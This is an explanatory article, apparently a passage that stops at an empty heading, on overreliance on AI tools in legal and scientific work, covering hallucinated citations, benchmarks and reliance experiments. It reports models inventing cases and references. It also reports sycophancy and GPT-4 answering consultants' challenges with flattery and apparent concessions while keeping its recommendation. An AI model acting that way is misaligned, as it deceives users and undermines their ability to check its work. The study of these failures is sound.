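# Overreliance on AI tools in scientific and legal practice

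## What does it mean to rely too much, or too little, on an AI tool?

Overreliance on an AI tool means acting on wrong output that the user should have checked or rejected. Underreliance means rejecting or redoing output that is right. Researchers had studied both for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics before people could use chatbots for legal research, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. In law and science, these failures also affect people other than the user, because judges rule on briefs and laboratories plan experiments around published findings.

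Overreliance on AI tools is more likely to make the news than underreliance, which is harder to notice. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known legal example, lawyers filed a brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that skilled professionals also fall for output that sounds plausible. When a lawyer relies too little on AI and spends an evening rewriting a sound summary, the filed document is still sound, so only the client paying for the extra hours has much reason to notice.

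### The tools, and why some of them invent sources

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini lets the user converse with a language model, an AI system trained to produce text. Unless the assistant also runs a search, its reply comes from patterns the model learned in training. A retrieval-augmented tool first searches a collection of documents, then uses a language model to write an answer based on the results. Legal publishers sell tools of this kind, such as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, that search their case databases.

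AI agents complete several steps without waiting for instructions. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives the example of a system that researches a regulation, drafts a document, identifies pitfalls and revises the draft. One American lawyer told the institute, the research arm of a company that sells legal software, that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far", because they wanted to enter a prompt and then review the result.

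Predictive models sort or score things rather than write prose. A scientific example is a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. A legal example is technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant for a lawsuit. Lawyers can measure its errors with two standard figures, recall (the share of the relevant documents that the software found) and precision (the share of its selections that are relevant).

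Language models have a distinctive failure called hallucination, in which they produce made-up content as if it were fact. This happens because a model builds text piece by piece, each time picking a continuation that is likely given everything before it. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern (two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated title, a page, a court, a year), and a model trained on many of them can complete the pattern fluently without looking up the case. The likely continuation is usually correct for a famous decision, which appears often in the training text, but for an obscure point of law it may be a believable case name attached to a believable number.

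In a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a federal judge described a law clerk who had finished a memo and, out of curiosity, had an AI platform write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which platform the clerk had used, which limits what we can learn from the story, because Jaitley and colleagues point out that tools with access to a case database can reduce the risk of fake cases. Other mistakes, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to remove.

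### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

In a 2004 review of research on automation, John Lee and Katrina See distinguished trust, an attitude about how well a tool will perform, from reliance, the behaviour of acting on its output. Williams (2026) applies this distinction to lawyers in *From Process to Evidence*. Trust affects reliance, most strongly when a system is too complex to understand fully, but so do workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own ability. A lawyer with a midnight deadline may paste in a paragraph she doubts, while a chemist who thinks highly of a chat assistant may not use it because his employer has banned it.

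People's attitudes to AI tools do not always match their behaviour. Buntz (2026), in *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*, reported on a survey of 150 laboratory scientists by the software company Sapio Sciences. Only 27% thought that public generative AI tools met their scientific needs "very well", yet 45% were using such tools for work through personal accounts. And 81% would trust an AI suggestion only if they could review the evidence behind it. That last figure records what scientists want from a tool, but a questionnaire about trust cannot establish how many of them open the evidence once they have it. Measuring overreliance requires observing what people do with output already known to be right or wrong.

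In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation beyond its abilities, and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have helped. Misuse in this sense does not imply bad intent. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, misuse corresponds to overreliance and disuse to underreliance, and either can spoil the result. One cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it.

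Calibration is the match between a person's confidence in a tool and how often the tool is right. The word also applies to a tool's own stated confidence. If answers marked "90% certain" are right nine times in ten, the tool is well calibrated. A person's confidence has to match the tool's accuracy on each task, and an impression formed on one task can mislead on the next. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. Her experience with the summaries may be of little use in judging how well the tool drafts arguments.

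Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. Good calibration is not enough to achieve this. A user who knows that a tool is right 90% of the time and accepts everything it produces is perfectly calibrated on average but catches none of its errors.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Each answer from a tool is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a tool gives two people the same 100 answers, 90 of them right.

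| Outcome | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | 88 | 50 |
| Right answer, rejected (underreliance) | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong answer, accepted (overreliance) | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | 3 | 9 |
| Errors that remain | 7 | 1 |
| Answers to redo | 5 | 49 |

Two rates describe how each person relies on the tool: the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they catch. A accepts 88 of 90 right answers (98%) and catches 3 of 10 wrong ones (30%). B accepts 50 of 90 right answers (56%) and catches 9 of 10 wrong ones (90%).

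When a tool is usually right, the number of correct decisions hardly distinguishes a person who checks its answers from one who never does. A's 91 correct decisions look far better than B's 59, but a person who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would score 90. Both rates therefore have to be reported side by side.

Which user does better depends on how much harm an undetected error does compared with the work of redoing an answer. Let *E* be the loss from an error that gets through and *R* the loss from redoing one answer. User A then loses 7*E* + 5*R*, and user B loses *E* + 49*R*. B does better when 6*E* is greater than 44*R*, or when *E* is more than about 7.3 times *R*. If redoing an answer takes half an hour, B does better when an undetected error does more harm than losing three hours and forty minutes of work. An error in private reading notes probably does less harm than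 that. An invented case in a filed brief does much more, and can bring a sanction, a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct. Williams similarly argues that a rate of fabricated citations that is acceptable in an exploratory memo would not be acceptable in a court filing.

Simpler policies do better when an error is either minor or very serious relative to redoing an answer. Accepting everything leaves ten errors, which is better than A's approach only if an error is less bad than redoing about 1.7 answers. Redoing everything takes 100*R* and is better than B's approach only if an error is worse than redoing 51 answers. These comparisons assume that checking is free and redone work is correct. Both assumptions make B's approach look better than it is, because B probably checks more and certainly redoes more.

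The balance also changes when the tool improves. If both users get a tool that is right 99 times in 100 and keep their old rates, A lets through 0.7 errors per hundred answers and redoes 2.5 answers, while B lets through 0.1 errors and redoes about 45 answers. B's caution would be worthwhile only if letting through an error were at least about 71 times as bad as redoing an answer. Habits that made sense with an older tool can therefore become underreliance even if the user changes nothing.

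Measuring either rate also requires knowing which answers were right. This is practical in technology-assisted review, where lawyers can read a sample of the documents and count the tool's errors. But Williams notes that judging an AI-written legal memo can take as much work as writing it from scratch.

### Errors a reader can see and errors that leave a gap

The catch rate hides a difference between kinds of mistake. An error of commission is present in the output: a false quotation, a case that does not exist, a misstatement of what a court decided. The user can compare it with the record, though the effort varies. Looking up whether a case exists takes a moment, while finding out whether a paragraph misreads the case means reading the case. (In the automation literature the phrase can also describe the user's own act of following wrong advice.)

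An error of omission occurs when the output leaves out something it should contain, such as a controlling precedent, which the court must follow. Nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Williams argues that the only way to find such omissions is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. He cites a New York judge who lists filings that ignore the state's controlling appellate authority among the major problems with AI-generated papers. Williams's claim may be slightly too strong, since an expert will sometimes notice an omission from memory, but it holds for readers without that expertise.

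If six of the ten wrong answers contain a false citation and the other four leave out an authority, a user who checks every citation against a database will catch the first six and miss the other four. Checking citations can't raise her catch rate above 60%, however carefully she checks them.

### How many lawyers, judges and researchers use AI

Surveys measure whether people use AI tools, not how much they rely on them. A lawyer who accepts every answer and one who redoes every answer both count as users. The figures also depend heavily on whether the question is about an organisation or a person, and on which tools it mentions.

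In Thomson Reuters' yearly survey, the share of legal organisations actively using generative AI (AI that produces new content on request) rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025). *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal* (Warren, 2026) puts the 2026 share at 43% of law firms and corporate legal departments. Williams gives "roughly 40%" for the same year, but that figure includes tax, risk and government professionals as well as lawyers. For that figure, the Thomson Reuters Institute surveyed 1,514 people in 27 countries in October and November 2025. It drew them from Thomson Reuters' own lists and screened them for familiarity with AI, which very likely raised the share.

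Surveys that ask individuals about their own AI use report higher numbers. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am. Personal use at work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, while only 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose tools. Most respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. The earlier figures counted general-purpose tools, and LawNext doesn't make clear whether the new one also includes legal-specific products, so a change in wording might explain part of the increase. Other 2026 surveys also report high use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers, and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) puts weekly use among law-firm attorneys at 70%.

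The survey data on judges are better than data from a vendor's mailing list. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the court types they covered, and 112 responded. Asked how often they used any of twelve named tools in their work as a judge, 38.4% answered "never" for all twelve. Just over 60% had used at least one, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. On a later question, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using a listed tool. Some of those fifteen may not have counted occasional use.

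Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, and under 2% of the judges had AI draft documents that go into the case file. The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. The 60% of respondents who reported using an AI tool is subject to a sampling error of roughly nine points either way. If none of the judges who didn't respond had ever used one, the share in the full sample would be 69 of 502, or 14%. That assumption is extreme, but the data don't rule out a figure well below 60%.

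Researchers' answers vary just as much with the question. The publisher Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* reports that overall use of AI tools grew from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"* gives the sample as 2,430 researchers in August 2025. A smaller share, 62%, used AI specifically for research or publication tasks, up from 45%, according to Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research*. That share is close to the result of a survey by Elsevier, a rival publisher. *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025) reports that 58% had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier, and Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* repeats the 58% figure.

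AI use can be higher in smaller, more specialised groups. PolicyViz (2026) summarised an April and May 2026 survey of 322 members of an American association for public policy research. Of these members, 84% had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and nearly two-thirds used one at least weekly.

In June 2024 the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two big German research organisations, ran a large survey without a publisher's involvement. They invited all their employees, and 6,215 researchers gave complete answers, according to 190researchblog's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*. Digital Watch's *Most German researchers now use AI* reported that about 80% used AI in their work. The questionnaire asked about AI tools in general, so software that classifies microscope images could count as well as chat assistants.

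## How often are the tools wrong, and which errors can a user see?

Published error rates for AI tools in law and science run from almost zero to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers tested and what they counted as an error. The tools tested include models that answer without searching and products that search a case database first. Some studies count only citations to nonexistent cases or papers, while others also count real sources cited for claims they don't support.

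### Answers to legal questions

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how well four general-purpose models could answer questions about American case law without a database to search. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and ran more than 800,000 queries, covering 14 kinds of question. The easy questions were about which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. The hardest were about the case's central holding, the legal rule the decision stands for.

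For nine kinds of question, the researchers compared the answers with existing records. The other five kinds had no recorded answer, so the researchers asked the same model twice and counted an error when its two answers contradicted each other. This check misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer twice, so the error rates for those five kinds are minimums.

The models' error rates on questions with a recorded answer ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, though later papers often quote the range as 58% to 82%. When asked whether one case agreed with another, the models were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. They did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes about any case, and every case in that test was real.

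Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented tools as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI tool. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims with 202 questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not keep only the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

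| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others by division. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only the company's own practice guides, has a headline rate as low as that of Lexis+ AI because it left most questions without a usable answer. When it did give an answer with sources, the answer was wrong or unsupported almost half the time. Westlaw's high rate may be partly due to its longer answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be wrong.

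All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 on the same questions, so retrieval helped. LexisNexis's claim was true in a narrow sense, because its links usually led to real documents. But when Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case that a different judge had decided.

Grading these answers involves judgement. A fourth person who re-graded 48 of them agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two tools means little. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool just after the test, and lawyers can't use the 2024 figures to judge how today's products perform.

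A later test, Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), gave better results. In July 2025 Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which searches the web by default, scored 80%. Markers could give partial credit, so 80% does not mean that exactly one answer in five was wrong. The legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources.

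Neither Westlaw nor Lexis appears in those results. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If the vendors that withdrew scored badly, the published scores overstate how well the tools on the market perform overall. Vals also disclosed that at least one participant is its customer.

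### Invented citations in drafted documents

Someone who asks for a finished legal document, rather than an answer to a question, gets many citations at once. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how many of these are made up. They collected court filings known to contain AI hallucinations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving the plaintiff's court fees, with details of her finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

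Liu and her co-authors gave 92 of these prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point up to late 2025. The resulting documents contained over 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked them all against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name.

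GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, released more than a year later, invented 6.57%. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

Newer models also put more citations into each document, and they cite more obscure cases than GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark decisions. The median case in GPT-3.5's documents had been cited in over 500 other opinions, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o release. A lesser-known case may fit the facts better and make a stronger argument, but it is harder to verify.

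The experiment is good evidence that a newer model can be worse at this, but weaker evidence of how often AI-drafted filings contain inventions. The prompts came from filings where AI had already gone wrong, so they probably overrepresent the kinds of request that lead to inventions. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues counted a real case as correct even if the document misdescribed what it decided, which lowers the measured error rate. All eight models came from one company, and none was released in 2026.

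### From a rate per citation to a risk per brief

Even a rate as low as 1.23% matters, because one invented case makes a brief defective and each citation adds another chance of one. If a model invents each citation independently with probability *p*, a document with *n* citations contains at least one invented citation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Invention rate per citation | Risk with 11 citations | Risk with 40 citations | Average inventions in 40 citations |
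|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 13% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 53% | 93% | 2.6 |
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 96% | over 99.9% | 10 |

Documents in Liu's experiment had roughly 11 citations on average, if each model wrote one document per prompt. A substantial brief has closer to 40. For a 40-citation brief to have only a 5% risk of containing an invented citation, a model would have to invent no more than about 0.13% of its citations, or one in 780. The lowest rate in the experiment was almost ten times higher.

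The independence assumption is probably wrong. A model may invent several cases in a row on an obscure point and none on a settled one. Clustering leaves the average number of invented cases unchanged but concentrates them in fewer documents. In an extreme example where every affected brief contained ten invented cases, a rate of 6.57% would affect about 26% of 40-citation briefs rather than 93%. The table's risk figures are therefore best read as upper estimates for unchecked drafts, while the last column does not depend on the assumption.

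### Models from 2026

More recent tests suggest that how often a model invents citations depends heavily on whether it searches. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared 33 models, including some from 2026, on questions about Thai law, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the law or the numbered section did not exist. With a search tool available, the 13 proprietary models had hallucination rates at or near zero. The high rates came from small models that rarely or never used the tool. One of these, Qwen3-8B, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited.

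That encouraging result may not carry over to American briefs, because the Thai legal questions in this test depend on statutes, and models seem to handle statutes much better than court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents in exam answers by three older models and found that 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the laws were false. The newest of the three models, OpenAI's o3, hallucinated most often.

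Search also can't help much if the right case is not among the results and the model uses the closest match instead. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do in that situation. Each of the 5,314 items was a passage from a court opinion that cites another case, with the description of that case's holding blanked out. The model had to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

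Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items where the correct one was not listed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model, did best, and the older GPT-4o-mini did worst. When the correct holding was always listed, Gemini chose it 88% of the time, so a lawyer who tried it only on questions with a findable answer would get a misleadingly good impression. Demir used cheap models and set their reasoning to a low level, so larger models given more time might do better.

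Some of these rates also depend heavily on the list of real laws or cases that researchers check against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same text from four AI systems against two copies of a national legal registry, built from the same source ten weeks apart. The hallucination rates were 15% to 21% against the earlier copy and 0.1% to 1.1% against the later one, and the systems ranked in a different order. If a registry is missing a real law, a correct citation to that law looks invented. *NitiBench+* dealt with this problem by leaving out citations that could not be confirmed or ruled out using its collection of statutes. Liu and her co-authors used two databases, one of them commercial.

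### Invented references in science

Language models invent scientific references as well as legal citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces measurements of this problem back to Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%.

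The average has not simply fallen since then. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises a 2026 test by Xu and colleagues in which 13 models had hallucination rates between 14% and 95%. A range that wide makes a general figure for "AI" nearly useless to a researcher choosing a tool.

Hallucinated references are also more common for recent literature. In *GhostCite* (2026), 27.61% of the references that models dated to 2000 were hallucinated, and the share rose steadily to 98.75% for 2025. Training data includes little or nothing from the newest papers, so a model without search is close to its least reliable when a user asks for the latest work on a topic. References to famous papers were much more likely to be real. When the researchers repeated their requests, the references that recurred were well-known ones, while invented references tended to change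 between runs.

This can be consistent with Dahl and colleagues' finding that models did better on newer court cases, because a decision can be new by legal standards and still be years older than a model's training data. Both results fit the idea that models do better with sources that appear often in their training text, as does Dahl and colleagues' finding of fewer errors on prominent cases.

A literature tool that searches an index of papers should avoid most invented references, for the same reason that a legal research tool does. It can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, or summarize a tentative finding as if it were firm. A count of invented references doesn't include either error.

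### Which errors a reader is likely to notice

Liu and colleagues sort faulty legal citations into five types, based on mistakes in real filings. The table ranks these types by how easily a reader could find the error. The ranking is inferred from the work each check requires because, as Williams points out, existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how likely users are to notice.

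| Error, easiest to find first | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", from a 2025 filing | A search that finds nothing |
| Mismatched name | A citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* whose volume and page number lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* | The same search, plus a look at the name |
| Misquotation | "Exclusions" inside quotation marks where the original has "carve-outs" | Opening the case and searching for the quoted words |
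| Wrong page | Page 511 for a passage on page 514 | A copy with the official page numbers, which free archives often lack |
| Misrepresentation | A case cited for a rule that it does not contain | Reading the case and understanding it |

None of these mistakes stands out to a reader who doesn't know the cases. An invented case is at the top of the list only because a quick search of a complete database gives a fairly clear answer. Liu's tests of automated checking give some support for this order, since the best system found every non-existent case but missed about half of the wrong page numbers.

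Wrong page numbers are hard to find but usually do little harm, since the case still supports the argument. A false description of what a case says is more serious because it can state the opposite of the law on the disputed point, and a reader who confirms that the case exists may feel reassured and stop checking. Magesh and colleagues argue that this makes such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 933 involve a real authority cited for something it does not support.

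Background knowledge helps users catch some of these errors. One answer from Westlaw's tool included the false claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. Any American lawyer should notice this error, because a state court has no power to do that. But another answer gave the opposite of the actual holding in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying victims of loan fraud. Both versions of the holding are plausible, so only someone who had read the case would notice the mistake.

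An error can also fall outside all five types. A case may be real and accurately quoted but no longer good law because a later court overruled it. Lexis+ AI described one California decision, *Arturo D.*, as a valid precedent and linked to the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product was suppressing citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law, while leaving the statements based on them in the answer. If so, a feature meant to protect users removed the citations they needed to spot the error.

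Errors in scientific references can be ranked in a similar way. A search will usually expose an invented paper. A familiar author's name is poor evidence that a paper exists, because Walters and Wilder found that fabricated references often combined real authors with fictitious titles. If the paper is real but the year or journal is wrong, the search will probably turn up the correct details, and the damage is small. Users have to read a paper to find out that it doesn't support the sentence citing it.

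### Why reading cannot reveal an omission

Suppose a memo cites five cases for a rule, and all five are real and accurately described. If a higher court rejected the rule last month, the memo could still be worded exactly as it would be if the rule stood, so no reader could detect the error from the text alone.

Technology-assisted review avoids this problem because lawyers can sample the documents that the software rejected, whereas a generated memo comes with no rejected documents to sample. Williams argues that a judgement about one memo does not generalise to the next, because each generated document is a single piece of writing.

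Most of the error rates above do not count omissions. Magesh and colleagues marked an answer as correct if everything in it was true and relevant, even when it did not fully address the question. Liu and her co-authors checked the citations in each document but did not look for missing ones. A tool could therefore do well on either measure while regularly missing the most important case.

The Vals test came closer to measuring omissions, because law firms supplied model answers and the sources they expected to see. When one question asked for a survey of the law in all 50 states, markers could see that Alexi had given only an incomplete summary from a secondary source, because someone had already done the research.

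## Why do trained professionals accept wrong answers?

Lawyers have filed cases invented by AI tools, even though an invented case is easier to catch than a missing precedent, because a quick search exposes it. Most people who accept such errors know how to find them, so lack of training does not explain the problem. Some causes lie in the tool, which can present a wrong answer as persuasively as a right one. Others lie in the user's limited attention, or in the workplace, where there is a deadline and perhaps a colleague who will read the document next.

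The experiments that measure these causes most precisely used laypeople. Studies of consultants, doctors and judges measure different things, often less directly. The figures from laypeople are therefore better evidence of how the causes work than of how often lawyers or chemists accept wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that look as good as right ones

A language model can write false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that this fluency encourages lawyers and judges to defer to output they should question. Her argument is legal rather than experimental, but in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from the way a model explains it.

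Researchers recruited 301 American adults online and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answer. Some were multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others were trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability the model computed for its answer. Chat assistants do not usually display that number.

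The comparison uses AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
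| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal numbers contained useful information about when they were likely to be wrong, but almost none of it reached the reader. Participants' confidence fell sharply when explanations began with "I am not sure". The 122 participants in the table saw ordinary explanations, which did not give them enough information to recognize likely errors.

Length itself also raised confidence among another 179 participants, who saw explanations of three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a paragraph of roughly 60 to 115. The Bayes factor for long over short explanations was 25, which means that the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not. The extra text did not help them spot errors, as the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The long answers from Westlaw's tool had more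 room for errors, and their length may also have made them look more trustworthy.

These participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and the researchers had picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the subject can judge an answer by little except its prose. The result probably applies best to professionals outside their own field, such as a contracts lawyer reading about immigration law.

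Displaying a model's internal confidence would solve only part of the problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

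### Asking the model to check itself

A user who doubts an answer may ask the model whether it is sure. The reply is useful only if the model responds differently when the answer is wrong. If a model confirms nine in ten of its right answers and nine in ten of its wrong ones, a confirmation gives the user no evidence that the answer is right. A retraction is equally uninformative if the model retracts nine in ten of both.

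Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, leads to indiscriminate retractions and also affects answers that nobody challenges. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that an agreeable model reinforces what users already believe and discourages them from evaluating its output. They base this on a review of earlier research. A lawyer who asks a model to support an argument could easily mistake its agreement for a second opinion. However, evidence that models reinforce beliefs doesn't show how often professionals act on bad output as a result.

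Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and others. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and they tried to validate its advice as they went. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in GPT-4's replies.

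When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency but kept the same conclusion. With more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies also included large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested. A model can therefore appear to concede, as in the reply "You are correct in your assessment", without changing its advice.

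The study is good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote when consultants challenged it, but weaker evidence of how its replies affected them. Walsh reports no comparison group and doesn't say how many people accepted a wrong recommendation after arguing with the model. The sample size is also unclear, because Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. The 72 may be the consultants who challenged the model. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending a recommendation was not necessarily a fault.

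More recent research does suggest that language models can change people's minds. Moody's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports on a June 2026 study. Moody cautions that participants spent an average of 14 minutes in conversation, which may be more attention than most people give to opposing views in daily life. That caveat matters less at work, where a professional may well spend 14 minutes or more on one problem with a chat assistant. But the study's participants faced deliberate attempts to persuade them, which is a different situation from checking a draft.

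### Accepting an answer one could have worked out

Polished prose matters less when users can work out the answer themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although 10 cents comes to mind first.

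In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. Participants decided whether to open the chat. Shaw told PsyPost in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that this choice is important because showing people an AI answer differs from letting them decide whether to ask for one.

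The table gives the share of puzzles participants solved, including those where they had access to the assistant but did not use it. In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right.

| Study | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
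| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people opened the AI chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the assistant was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own.

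The 79.8% figure exaggerates the assistant's influence because its wrong answers were already tempting. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. If wrong advice affected only those who opened the chat, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. That assumption is reasonable because people in the second study who rarely opened the chat did about as well as people without it.

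Effort plays a part. With the bonus and feedback, participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% without. They still solved far fewer puzzles when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant. The loss was 19 points with the bonus and feedback and 12 points without, although this difference could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and feedback together, so the study can't show which made people more careful.

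People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The link with trust is hard to interpret because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Some may have reported high trust because they had just used the assistant and believed it had helped.

Professionals differ from these participants in ways that could make them more or less likely to accept wrong answers. They have more to lose from an error and know the subject better. But checking a legal memo takes far longer than solving a puzzle about a bat and a ball, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people tend to accept a model's output when a task demands more attention than they can spare.

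### Misjudging one's own work and the tool's record

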